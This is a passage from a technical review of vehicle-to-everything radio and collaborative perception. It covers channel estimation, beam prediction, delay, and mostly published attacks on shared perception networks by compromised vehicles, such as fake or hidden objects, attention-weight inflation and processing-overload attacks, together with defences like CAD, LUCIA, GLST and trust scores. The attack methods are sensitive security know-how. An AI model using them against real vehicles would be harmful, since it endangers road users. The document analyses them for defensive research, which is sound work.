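In IEEE 802.11p, the Wi-Fi-based standard for V2X radio, a transmitter spreads a message over 52 frequencies. Four of these carry pilots, signals that the receiver knows in advance and can use to measure the channel. A message of 50 symbols lasts 0.4 milliseconds, so the channel between oncoming cars may change during the message. Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *Simplified Temporal Convolutional-Based Channel Estimation for a WiFi Vehicular Communication Channel*, call the pilots insufficient at high speed. Receivers can treat decoded data as extra pilots, but a wrongly decoded symbol then introduces an error into the next channel estimate. Neural networks can reduce the errors in these estimates.

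According to Ngorima, Helberg and Davel's *REACH* (2026), most researchers test such networks only on the type of channel used in training. *REACH* analyses a network trained on three simulated channel types and tested on those and three others. The network's performance differed little between familiar and unfamiliar channels, even after the researchers shrank it by 60%. On one familiar channel, the best classical method always got at least about 0.4% of the bits wrong, while the network's error rate was several orders of magnitude lower. These results are encouraging, but they all come from simulation. The tests also covered new surroundings but no speeds higher than those in training, because the unfamiliar channels had Doppler shifts of 300 to 700 Hz and the training channels went up to 1,200 Hz.

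Real recordings give a much worse result for another learned radio function, beam prediction. Millimetre-wave links use far higher frequencies than 5.9 GHz and carry more data, but they need narrow beams. A roadside unit may have to choose among 64 directions for each passing car, and trying all of them takes time. A beam predictor instead estimates the best direction from cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positions and recent signal measurements. *System-Level Comparison of Multimodal and In-Band mmWave Sensing for Beam Prediction* (Orimogunje, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right beam was among its model's top five guesses 98% of the time in a single recorded scenario from the DeepSense 6G dataset.

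*BeamGuard* (Orimogunje, Vukobratovic and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model on more of the same dataset. On the two scenarios that supplied its training data, one recorded by day and one by night, the model's top five guesses included the right beam 89.7% of the time. On two new scenarios, the figure fell to 9.3% and 21.7%. Five random guesses from the 64 beams would include the right one 7.8% of the time, so the model did little better than chance on the first new scenario.

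The model's input even included the measured strength of all 64 beams over the previous 0.8 seconds. At the familiar sites, a rule that assumes the last best beam will stay the best scored 74.5% without any training. No score is available for this rule at the new sites, but it has no training on particular streets that could cause errors there. The network seems to have learned to use the measurements in a way that depends on the sites where it was trained.

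Link quality fell less than the accuracy of the beam predictions, because neighbouring beams often carry a usable signal. Orimogunje and colleagues count an outage when the chosen beams capture less than 40% of the best available power. The outage rate rose from 0.6% at the familiar sites to 4.1% and 22.4% at the new ones.

Training on local data helps the model adapt to new conditions. When it had trained only on daytime or only on nighttime data and was tested on the other, its top-five accuracy was 51% or 54%, depending on which it had trained on. Further training on a fifth of the data from the new condition raised these figures to 74% and 81%. This approach suits a roadside unit, which stays in one place and can label its own data by occasionally trying all the beams.

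### Three metres in a tenth of a second

Collaborative perception needs more than a readable message, because the content must also match the present. A car at 30 m/s has moved 3 m when data about it are 100 milliseconds old. Whether that matters depends on how much error the task tolerates. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, reaches 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long whose box has slipped 3 m along the road, the ratio is

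$$\frac{4.5 - 3}{4.5 + 3} = 0.2.$$

The stricter limit of 0.7 allows a slip of only 0.8 m, which the car covers in 26 milliseconds. The limit of 0.5 allows 1.5 m, or 50 milliseconds. In city traffic at 10 m/s, the car takes three times as long to cover these distances.

Delay adds to other errors. Let $\tau$ be the age of the data, $\delta$ the difference between the two vehicles' clocks, $s$ the sender's error about its own position and $\theta$ the error about its heading, in radians. An object at distance $R$ from the sender that moves at speed $v$ then appears in the wrong place by up to roughly

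$$e = v(\tau + \delta) + s + R\,\theta.$$

An object 50 m from the sender can be off by 3.67 m in total, with 3 m from a delay of 100 milliseconds, 0.3 m from a clock difference of 10 milliseconds, 0.2 m from a position error of the same size, and 0.17 m from a heading error of 0.2 degrees.

The largest term is also the easiest to correct. If the message carries a time stamp and the receiver knows the object's speed, the receiver can move the object's reported position forward. If the object brakes at 8 m/s² in the meantime, the remaining error is only 4 cm after 100 milliseconds but reaches 1 m after half a second. A clock error is harder to correct because it makes the time stamp wrong. Intermediate fusion makes the correction even harder because a feature map contains no list of objects with speeds.

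Packet loss affects the fusion methods unequally. If 1% of packets are lost independently, a list of boxes that fits into one packet arrives 99% of the time, but a feature map that needs 67 packets arrives complete only about half the time ($0.99^{67} \approx 0.51$). The sender could resend the missing packets, but that adds delay. Real losses also tend to come in bursts, for example when a lorry drives between two cars. The lorry may hide a pedestrian from the car behind it and also weaken the radio signal that could have reported that pedestrian.

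### Systems built to cope

Runsheng Xu and colleagues (2022) designed *V2X-ViT* to handle late and misplaced data. The network takes the age of each feature map as an input and combines features over windows of several sizes, so that a slightly shifted object can still match. They tested it on V2XSet, a simulated dataset, with a delay of 100 milliseconds and random errors, typically 0.2 m in position and 0.2 degrees in heading. The scores are average precision, in per cent, at the strict overlap limit of 0.7. Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

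| Method | Perfect data | Late and misplaced data |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Late fusion | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Early fusion | 71.0 | 38.4 |
| V2X-ViT | 71.2 | 61.4 |

Collaboration without special precautions made perception worse than it was with no partners. V2X-ViT lost about ten points but kept most of the benefit of collaboration. However, every message had the same delay, whereas real delays vary.

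*Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (Wei et al., 2023) deals with irregular delays. Its method uses a sender's earlier messages to estimate how the contents of each cell of the map, viewed from above, are moving, then shifts the features to where they should be now. It performed better than the methods it was compared with, both on a simulated dataset and on DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings from Chinese roads. *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (Ren et al., 2024) addresses lost messages by predicting their content from earlier ones.

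Both methods rely on the recent past, so they have little information when a car has just come into range, or when a child steps out from behind a bus during an interruption. The real recordings are also easier than open traffic in one respect, because DAIR-V2X pairs a single car with a stationary roadside unit. Even with real recordings, researchers usually create the delay themselves by giving the model an older frame, so the delay is unrelated to how crowded the radio channel was.

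### Honest errors as large as attacks

A receiver could reject shared data that disagree too much with its own or with everyone else's, but honest vehicles also disagree. Suppose that honest reports of an object's position along the road have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that an insider attacker's reports have the same kind of error plus a shift of 2 m. A threshold of 1.5 m rejects 13% of honest reports and misses 31% of the false ones. A threshold of 3 m rejects only 0.3% of honest reports but misses 84% of the false ones. No threshold keeps both error rates low, and an attacker who keeps the shift smaller than the usual honest error will pass almost any usable check.

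The error in honest cars' messages also changes with speed and delay, so a threshold that suits a city street may reject honest cars on a motorway. The receiver could allow more error for older messages. But the sender writes the time stamp, so an insider attacker could claim that its data are old and get a more lenient check.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often honest vehicles fail such checks. One defence, MATE, lowers a vehicle's trust score when it fails to report objects it should be able to see. With no attack under way, MATE flagged an honest vehicle in 12.9% of ten-frame sequences in OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and 27.8% of those in V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings. The rate was probably higher in V2X-Real partly because detectors miss more in real data. With the same detector, a single vehicle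 missed an ordinary car in 9% of simulated frames and 33% of real ones.

Their attack uses a physical object that looks like a car from one side and like almost nothing from another, so that honest vehicles contradict each other. It raised the share of sequences in which MATE flagged the honest victim to 87.8% in simulation, almost seven times the normal rate. On V2X-Real it reached 55.2%, only twice the normal rate. Real noise made the attack less effective and also harder to tell apart from an ordinary day. (The experiments inserted the object into the recordings digitally.)

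Defences that ignore small disagreements avoid many of these false accusations, but the same tolerance lets real attacks through. ROBOSAC, for example, compares whole lists of detected objects, so one disputed car rarely changes its result. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ROBOSAC and two similar defences on simulated data. The defences had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 2.4% and caught every crude attack, but they detected only 6 to 10% of attacks that fabricate a single car.

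Liu and colleagues call this the "sensitivity-attribution dilemma", in which a defence sensitive enough to detect one false object will also flag honest vehicles when they disagree with one another. The dilemma is less severe for some designs. In Tao and colleagues' test, a defence in which vehicles also exchange maps of free and occupied space detected 71% of the fabricated cars with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. More evidence can separate honest errors from attacks better than any adjustment of the threshold. But the maps take up radio capacity and can also arrive late, and Liu and colleagues' object caused this defence to flag honest vehicles too.

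### Correct output that arrives too late

Delay can arise inside the receiving car as well as in the network. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who controls one vehicle in the group and knows the shared model completely can cause this delay by altering the feature map that the vehicle sends. The altered map makes the receiving car's model propose far more bounding boxes than there are objects.

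The victim then has to remove duplicate boxes. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, compares boxes with one another, and $M$ boxes form $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. In the AttFusion model, the attack raised the average number of boxes from 44 to 1,236, which gives about 800 times as many pairs. This breaks the assumption that processing takes roughly the same time whatever the neighbours send.

Wang and colleagues ran four models on a real test vehicle's computer and on faster hardware, using simulated sensor data from OPV2V. They counted an attack as successful if one frame took longer than 1.5 seconds to process.

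| Model | Normal time, vehicle computer | Time under attack, vehicle computer | Attacks successful | Time under attack, fast graphics card | Attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |

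The paper's headline 100% success rate applies to CoAlign, while V2VAM mostly stayed below the limit. CoAlign's designers built it to tolerate errors in the vehicles' positions, but this did not protect it from the attack, and it was the slowest of the four.

The limit of 1.5 seconds is generous. On the fast graphics card, AttFusion nearly always passes, but a car at 30 m/s travels 39 m in the 1.29 seconds that one frame takes. With CoAlign on the vehicle's own computer, it travels 122 m. Every box in the final result could be correct for the moment when the sensors recorded the scene, and the car would still be braking for traffic that has moved on. The failure probability therefore has to include time. With $L$ as the processing time and $D$ as the deadline, it becomes

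$$p = \Pr\,[\,f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ L > D\,].$$

A test that measures only accuracy leaves out the second condition.

Movement also made the attack harder. The attacker knows only the victim's previous feature map, and by the time its own message takes effect, both cars have moved. When Wang and colleagues left out the correction for this movement, Where2comm's slowdown fell from about 50-fold to less than twofold. But CoAlign slowed just as much without the correction. The attack would probably also be weaker in a fleet with several different models, since it depends on knowing the victim's network.

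The defences Wang and colleagues tried did not solve the problem. Training on attacked examples left most of the models unable to detect anything. A lower cap on the number of boxes reduced the slowdown, but processing could still take up to 20 times as long, and a strict cap may discard real cars in dense traffic. ROBOSAC restored much of the accuracy, but it runs the perception network repeatedly on different groups of neighbours, which increased the slowdown for AttFusion on the fast card from about 80-fold to almost 780-fold.

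A simple deadline looks more promising. Processing normally takes less than 100 milliseconds but usually far longer under attack, so honest and hostile cases overlap much less in processing time than in position error. A car that abandons the shared result after, say, 200 milliseconds and uses its own sensors cannot see as far, but it can still perceive its surroundings if it processes its own data separately. An attacker could still aim for delays just under the deadline. The car also cannot tell from a missed deadline which neighbour caused the overload, so the same neighbour can cause another in the next frame.

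## False data from authenticated vehicles in shared perception

A deadline protects a car from shared data that take too long to process, but not from false data that arrive on time. A valid signature does not protect against false data either, because it proves only who sent a message and that it arrived unaltered. In collaborative perception, these messages describe the whole street, including other cars and pedestrians.

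A car's computer processes sensor data, packs the result into a message and then signs it, so data changed before the signing step still receives a genuine signature. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one participating vehicle and alters its data in this way. Carmakers could run perception and signing inside sealed hardware, but Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult to deploy and note that such hardware has its own weaknesses. It would also sign whatever a manipulated sensor measured.

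Misbehaviour detection for awareness messages mostly checks whether a sender's reports about its own movement are consistent with each other. It doesn't help much here, because an attacker in shared perception can report its own position truthfully and lie only about a car in the next lane.

The attacker usually knows the victim's model as well. Intermediate fusion normally requires every vehicle to use the same feature extractor, so a compromised car contains a copy of the model its neighbours use. Most of the attacks below rely on this knowledge.

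### How one vehicle can change the fused picture

Let $V$ be the ego vehicle's sensor data, $A$ the attacker's, and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ those of the other, honest vehicles. Let $f$ stand for the processing before data are sent and $g$ for everything afterwards, including fusion and detection. The result is

$$y = g\big(f(V),\, f(A),\, f(X_1), \dots, f(X_n)\big).$$

The attacker sends $f(A) + \delta$ instead of $f(A)$. How much this changes $y$ depends on $g$.

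In late fusion, $g$ collects the boxes from all vehicles and removes duplicates. It keeps a box that only one vehicle reports, because the system is meant to share objects that other vehicles cannot see. An attacker can therefore trivially insert a false object, but hiding a real one is hard because the attacker can leave out only its own box, not delete those from other vehicles.

In early fusion, $g$ pools the laser points and runs a detector on them. The detector can report a car wherever it finds dense points in the shape of one, regardless of which vehicle supplied them. To hide a real car, the attacker has to counteract the points from honest vehicles that still lie on it. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the attacker's own points on the car with road surface hid the car in only 5% of cases. Adding misleading points around the car worked far better.

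In intermediate fusion, $g$ typically takes a weighted average of the vehicles' features at each location on the map. In a plain average of four vehicles, three honest values of 1 and one false value of −3 give 0, so a single contributor can cancel out three. Limiting the range of values would prevent this particular example. But many current models also compute the weights from the data, using a mechanism called attention. Each vehicle's features get a score for how well they match the ego vehicle's, and a higher score means a larger share of the average. If $N$ vehicles, including the ego vehicle, start with equal scores and the attacker raises its own by $\Delta$, its share becomes

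$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N - 1}.$$

With five vehicles, $\Delta = 3$ raises the attacker's share from 20% to 83%. With 50 vehicles, the same increase gives it 29%, but $\Delta = 5$ gives it 75%. More honest neighbours dilute the attacker's influence, but a modest further increase in the attacker's score makes up for this. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents this expression as an upper limit on the attacker's share. That is true only if the attacker's unaltered data would not already have scored higher than the other vehicles' data.

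### From fifty false boxes to one missing car

*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (James Tu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack on intermediate fusion. It was designed to cause as many detection errors as possible. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it on simulated data, it produced an average of 56 false boxes and about four missed objects per frame, and average precision fell to nearly 1%. The errors were obvious, however, with boxes off the road or facing the wrong way. At a chosen spot, the attack succeeded only 14 to 22% of the time. It also assumed that the attacker had every vehicle's data for the current instant, which on a real road would arrive too late to use.

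Zhang and colleagues' own attacks use data from the previous frame and aim at a single place. The researchers tested insertion and removal in 300 simulated scenes each, with three to five connected vehicles and a target within 30 m of the victim. They counted an insertion as successful if any detected box overlapped the chosen spot at all, a lenient standard, and a removal as successful if no box did. The last column shows how often their defence, CAD, detected the attack.

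| Fusion and attack | Attack succeeded | CAD detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Late, insertion | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Late, removal | 0.3% | not tested |
| Early, insertion | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Early, removal | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Intermediate, insertion | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Intermediate, removal | 99.3% | 83.6% |

Average precision away from the target fell by less than four points in every case, so the rest of the scene looked normal. Randomly dropping 10% of the shared data, as an unreliable network might, lowered the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20%, partly because some of the false data never arrived. Removing objects from the victim's view was hard when the victim used FPV-RCNN, because that model merges candidate boxes in a second stage, somewhat like late fusion.

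They also recorded eight scenarios with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, applied the attacks to the recordings, and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on the results. In one scenario, the victim was turning right at a green light. With early fusion, a fake vehicle appeared in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped the car to let it pass. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while the attack hid a car approaching from behind. The attack failed in the last five frames, when it was too late to avoid a collision. These tests include real sensor noise, but eight replayed scenes are a small sample, and no victim was driving in live traffic.

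### Checking detected boxes against open space

CAD, short for Collaborative Anomaly Detection, checks whether detected objects agree with what the vehicles know about free and occupied space. It works as follows:

1. Each vehicle takes its own lidar scan, removes the points on the road surface and groups the rest into objects. It then divides the ground around it into occupied, free and unknown areas. Areas hidden behind objects are unknown, and so is everything more than 50 m away.
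2. It broadcasts this map, which takes about 10 KB, along with the motion of each object. Receivers use the motion to bring all the maps to the same point in time.
3. The receiver compares the maps. If one vehicle calls an area free and another calls it occupied, at least one of them is wrong. The receiver marks such areas as unknown, unless it can see them itself, in which case it trusts its own view.
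4. It compares the fused detections with the merged map. A box in free space suggests an insertion, and an occupied area with no box suggests a removal. If the mismatch covers a large enough area, the receiver raises an alarm.

An attacker can falsify only its own map, not those of honest vehicles. The whole check took 92 milliseconds on the type of computer used in test vehicles, slightly less than one lidar cycle.

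In the paper's headline result, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%, while the results for the individual targeted attacks are 81 to 84%. Wang and colleagues quote about 40% for removals. This seems to be the share of *all* missed objects that CAD flagged, including those that the detector missed without an attack, many of which were beyond the range of the maps. The higher figure is the right one for judging CAD as a defence against attacks, but a passenger might care more about the lower one, since a missed car is dangerous whatever the reason.

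Timing errors weaken CAD considerably. When frames had a 50% chance of being delayed by 100 milliseconds, CAD without the time correction in step 2 flagged only 35% of false boxes and 15% of missed objects at a false-positive rate below 5%. With the correction, it flagged 60% and 40%. Pedestrians are harder to check than cars because they occupy so little ground that ordinary map errors can look like an attack. The false-positive rate for pedestrians was about 12 percentage points higher.

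CAD needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the place under attack, so it assumes that vehicles' views overlap. In the simulated scenes, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim and 99.9% within 10 m. This is good coverage for city speeds, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 56 m to stop, and its own map extends only 50 m.

CAD's detection rate also depends on having other honest vehicles nearby. With only the victim's own map, it flagged 70 to 78% of false boxes instead of 80 to 85%, and 24 to 29% of missed objects instead of 38 to 43%. A car whose only connected neighbour is the attacker would be in this position, which may be common as long as few cars have the technology.

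### Comparing feature maps

Wang and colleagues designed SOMBRA, an attack that exploits attention directly. It makes small changes to the attacker's feature map that hide objects and increase the map's weight in the fusion. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a link to the victim, but no data from the other vehicles. Working without that data is realistic, because some of the victim's partners may be out of the attacker's radio range.

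In tests on the simulated OPV2V data, the SOMBRA attack hid a randomly chosen object that the victim's own lidar could see in over 99% of frames on the AttFusion and CoAlign models, 97% on V2VAM and 78% on Where2comm. With the same limited access, an earlier method succeeded in only 15% of frames on AttFusion and 1% on CoAlign. Since the victim's own sensor had measured these objects, the victim could probably have detected many of them without shared data. Having many honest neighbours did not prevent the attack. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected vehicles, AttFusion missed 40% of objects without an attack and 99% with one.

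The same paper proposes a defence, LUCIA, which compares the vehicles' feature maps before fusion. It first shrinks and normalises each map. For each vehicle $i$, it then adds up the distances between that vehicle's map and all the others to get a total $d_i$, and computes a trust score

$$T_i = 1 - \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}.$$

Finally, it uses these scores to scale the attention weights, so a vehicle with a score of 0 has no influence. This takes about a millisecond and requires no extra data from the neighbours. Against SOMBRA, the attacker scored 0 and honest vehicles scored 1. The victim still detected the target in 86 to 95% of frames when the target was in its line of sight.

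The fractions in the formula always add up to 1, so the trust scores always add up to $N - 1$, and LUCIA always takes away exactly one vehicle's worth of trust. This works when there is one obvious attacker, so tests with a single attacker do not reveal the problems it causes in other cases. If two attackers are equally far from everyone else, each keeps a score of at least 0.5. If there is no attacker, some honest vehicles still lose trust, and one with a very different view, perhaps because it is round a corner, can lose nearly all of its influence.

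*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) later tested LUCIA, and the results fit this analysis. Before any attack began, LUCIA's false-positive rate was 24.9%, perhaps because it singled out one vehicle in every group of four, though this explanation is a guess. Under attacks on one to three objects, it scored 0.47 to 0.54 at distinguishing attackers from honest vehicles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper proposes a competing defence, so independent confirmation would be useful.

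The size of the anomaly probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. SOMBRA tries to raise the attacker's weight across the whole map, which gives LUCIA many changes to detect. An attack on one object changes very little of the map. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a feature map with about 140,000 locations, where a slight shift in one car's position alters about 50 of them (less than 0.04%). LUCIA's trust score changed by less than 0.02 on average.

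Other defences that look for unusual features also need a large anomaly. MADE tests each partner on mismatches between detected objects and on the error left when a model reconstructs the shared features. CP-Guard+ uses distances between features, much as LUCIA does. Zhang, Zhang and Mao classify both as defences against untargeted errors. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GCP, an earlier defence from Tao's group, stopped Tu's crude attack every time. But its success rate was only 28% against a subtler untargeted attack that exploits the victim's blind areas, 12% against the insertion of a single object and 15% against a removal.

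### When the reference is wrong

To call a vehicle's data unusual, a defence needs something to compare them with. One option is the other vehicles, but this can fail even when most of them are honest. Suppose three honest vehicles look at a junction from different sides, so that their feature maps are at a distance of 1 from each other. Two attackers send identical maps, each at a distance of 1.5 from every honest one. The total distances are

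$$\text{honest: } 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, \qquad \text{attacker: } 0 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5.$$

The attackers are in the minority and still look more trustworthy than the honest vehicles, because honest vehicles in different places see different things.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, call this kind of agreement a pseudo-consensus. Their defence combines three measures. The first is the distance between whole feature maps, as in LUCIA. The second covers only places where the ego vehicle's detector is uncertain but its features respond strongly, since a small false change there can make an object appear or disappear. The third compares the spatial pattern of each partner's features with the ego vehicle's. A weighted sum of the three, with half the weight on the second, determines how much each partner contributes.

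He et al. tested the defence GLST with the Where2comm model on OPV2V. The attack, *Pretend Benign*, largely preserves the detections that the ego vehicle is confident about and places errors where the vehicle has little evidence. With four attackers, GLST kept average precision at 69% for an overlap threshold of 0.3, while precision fell severely with the defences it was compared with. Without an attack, the model scored 91% at the stricter threshold of 0.5, and it would score at least that at 0.3. Four attackers therefore reduced average precision by at least 22 percentage points even with GLST.

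The paper warns about coordinated attackers, but those in its experiments prepared their data independently, though with the same objective. They tried only to cause detection errors, not to raise their GLST trust scores. Attackers who worked together against this defence could do more damage.

GLST relies heavily on the ego vehicle as a trustworthy reference. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, object that an outside attacker can disturb that vehicle's lidar, so its own view may also be wrong. They use the last trusted frame as the reference instead. They measure the similarity of two frames by dividing the number of matching objects by the number of distinct objects across both. This ratio was around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

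This removes the need to trust the ego vehicle, but it assumes that the first frame is correct and, again, that the anomaly is large. If one car out of 20 disappears and everything else matches, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95. That is above the normal value, so the check would not detect the missing car.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defence. Tao and colleagues studied an adaptive attacker who uses the data that vehicles exchange to learn where their views overlap, then places false objects where honest vehicles are least likely to contradict them. The attacker needs one compromised vehicle, the shared model and, if the group uses CAD, the occupancy maps that CAD distributes. These maps help honest vehicles detect false data, but the attacker can also use them to find where detection would be difficult.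 If the vehicles share no such maps, the attacker can estimate them from the feature maps.

Wang and colleagues tested LUCIA against a different attack, in which the attacker copies the victim's own feature map and changes it only slightly so that its data look consistent. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the two defences. Its figures are defence success rates for CAD and, for LUCIA, the share of frames in which the target was still detected.

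| Defence | Attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Insertion | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| CAD | Removal | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| LUCIA with AttFusion | Removal | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| LUCIA with CoAlign | Removal | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| LUCIA with Where2comm | Removal | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| LUCIA with V2VAM | Removal | 85.9% | 55.7% |

(LUCIA's fixed-attack figures are for targets in the victim's line of sight. The paper does not split its adaptive results in this way, so the comparison is approximate.)

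CAD's performance fell far more under adaptive insertion attacks than under adaptive removal attacks, presumably because an attacker can choose where to put a fake car but can't move a real one, which is often in plain view of honest vehicles. CAD's false-positive rate also rose from 0.8% to 9.1% under the adaptive insertion attack. Adaptation made almost no difference against GCP because GCP was already missing most targeted attacks.

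LUCIA did better, though only one of the four models reached the "over 90%" claimed in the paper's introduction. When the adaptive attacker tried to hide every object at once, V2VAM missed 52% of objects despite the defence, compared with 19% under the fixed attack. The test favoured the attacker in one respect by giving it the victim's exact current feature map, which it would not have on the road. But the test covered only one strategy and one attacker, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against a different strategy.

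Keeping the model secret would not be a reliable defence. Wang and colleagues prepared attacks on one model and used them against another. Those prepared on AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM removed more than 99% of objects on each of the other models, although all the tests used the same simulated dataset. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) extends *Pretend Benign* to attackers with no access to the victim's model. It reports that these attacks also work on V2V4Real, a dataset of real recordings. The defence it proposes uses consistency over time and each vehicle's past behaviour, but a car that meets its neighbours for only ten seconds has little data for checking either.

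### Places that only the attacker can see

Some false reports are impossible to detect. Suppose a lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view and only one neighbour can see behind it. If a car is there, an honest neighbour reports it. If the space is empty, a malicious neighbour can send exactly the data that an honest vehicle would have sent if a car were there. The ego vehicle receives the same inputs in both cases, so any fusion method or check must give the same answer. If the ego vehicle believes the report, the attacker can make it perceive a car that isn't there, but if it rejects the report, it also loses the honest warning.

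A better neural network cannot solve this, because the inputs contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. More evidence could distinguish them, for example once the ego vehicle passes the lorry and its own sensors can observe the hidden area, but by then the vehicle may already have braked for a car that does not exist.

Hiding an object in such a place is even easier, because an attacker who is the only one to see a pedestrian can leave her out of its data. The ego vehicle is no worse off than it would be alone, as long as it treats the area as unknown. But if it takes the lack of a report to mean that the road is clear, collaboration has made it less safe.

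These are also the places where collaboration is most valuable, since a neighbour adds little where the ego vehicle already sees well. LUCIA's results show the effect. Against SOMBRA, it kept 86 to 95% of targets detected when the victim could see them, but only 38 to 72% when it could not. If the attacker's car is the only one with a view of an object, removing the attacker's influence also removes the evidence for the object. (The detector may have missed some of these hidden objects even without an attack.)

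More honest vehicles reduce the problem. If each of $n$ honest neighbours has a 30% chance of seeing a given spot, independently of the others, the chance that at least one can contradict a lie about it is

$$1 - 0.7^n,$$

which is 30% for one neighbour, 66% for three and 97% for ten. Real views are not independent, because the same lorry can block a whole queue of cars behind it. The gaps in coverage also move with the traffic, so nobody can certify in advance which places honest vehicles will be able to see.

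Zhang, Zhang and Mao think attacks in blind spots have a limited effect on safety because blind spots often lie behind other vehicles and several lanes away. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 m from the victim. This seems plausible for open roads with several lanes, but it is less reassuring on a narrow street, where a parked van can hide a pedestrian only a few metres ahead. There, the ego vehicle could at least use the occupancy maps to identify objects reported by only one neighbour and treat those reports as unconfirmed.

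## Deciding whether to trust vehicles met for seconds

A car cannot check a report about a place that only one neighbour can see, but it may already have checked other reports from that neighbour. A trust score summarises this record as a number. *Trust Management in the Internet of Vehicles* (Voon, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct trust, which a car builds from its own dealings with a neighbour, from indirect trust, which it takes from other cars' recommendations. Both take time to build, and two cars approaching each other on a fast road are in contact for about ten seconds.

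### A score built from past agreement

A common way to compute such a score is the beta model, which Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, use for their defence. It assumes that a neighbour passes each check with some unknown probability $\theta$. Before the first check, every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After $a$ consistent and $b$ inconsistent observations, $\theta$ follows a beta distribution with the parameters $\alpha = a+1$ and $\beta = b+1$, and the expected trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $n$ consistent observations and no inconsistent one, this gives

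$$\text{expected trust} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

The expected value of $\theta$ for an unknown vehicle starts at 0.5. If the vehicle passes one independent check a second, it takes 18 seconds to reach 0.95. An oncoming car that stays in range for 10 seconds has only reached 6/7, or about 0.86, when the two cars pass each other, and 11/12, or about 0.92, when it leaves range. The expected value also doesn't show how uncertain $\theta$ still is. After ten clean checks, there is an 8.6% chance ($0.8^{11}$) that $\theta$ is below 0.8. After 18, the chance is 1.4%.

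Whether 0.92 is enough depends on the decision. Suppose the score is the probability that the next report is true. If acting on a false report does 19 times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the car should act only above 0.95, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. For a report of a hidden pedestrian, ignoring a true report does far more harm than acting on a false one, so slowing down a little makes sense even when the report comes from a stranger with a score of 0.5.

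### Ten messages a second are not ten checks

Awareness messages arrive up to ten times a second, so it is tempting to count each one as a check. A stranger would then reach 0.95 after 1.8 seconds and 0.99 by the end of the encounter. But consecutive messages share the same sensor, the same satellite error and, if the sender is lying, the same lie. If each message's error has a correlation $\rho$ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily from message to message, then $n$ messages say as much about the average error as

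$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.82$, 100 messages are worth about ten. A useful new check needs something new, such as a different object or a second witness.

The model also assumes that $\theta$ stays the same, but an attacker can behave well until lying is worthwhile. Voon and colleagues call this the on-off attack in their list of attacks on trust systems. A neighbour that passes 18 checks and then fails one still scores 19/21, or 0.90. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore give negative evidence extra weight. If a failure counts nine times, the same neighbour's score drops to 19/29, or 0.66.

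Penalising failures more heavily also lowers the scores of honest cars. If each failure counts $w$ times as much as a success, the score of a car that passes a share $q$ of its checks tends towards $q/(q + w(1-q))$. When $w$ is 9, an honest car that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a score of 0.5, the same as a stranger.

A system can also discount old evidence, which limits how much trust an attacker can build up. One option in MATE moves the parameters slightly back toward their starting values at each step. If a car's evidence fades by 10% a second and it passes one check a second, its score never exceeds 0.92, however long it stays in view.

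### A new name wipes the record

When a neighbouring vehicle switches to a new pseudonym certificate, its count $n$ returns to zero. This matters little for two cars that travel together and change pseudonyms every five minutes, since each has a trust score below 0.95 for only 18 seconds out of every 300. Losing the count between encounters matters more, because two commuters who pass each other every morning start at 0.5 each time.

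Bad records disappear as well. An attacker whose score has fallen to 0.1 returns to 0.5 under its next name, so a score below a newcomer's is little punishment. Receivers can start all newcomers at a very low score, but this mostly penalizes honest cars that have just changed names.

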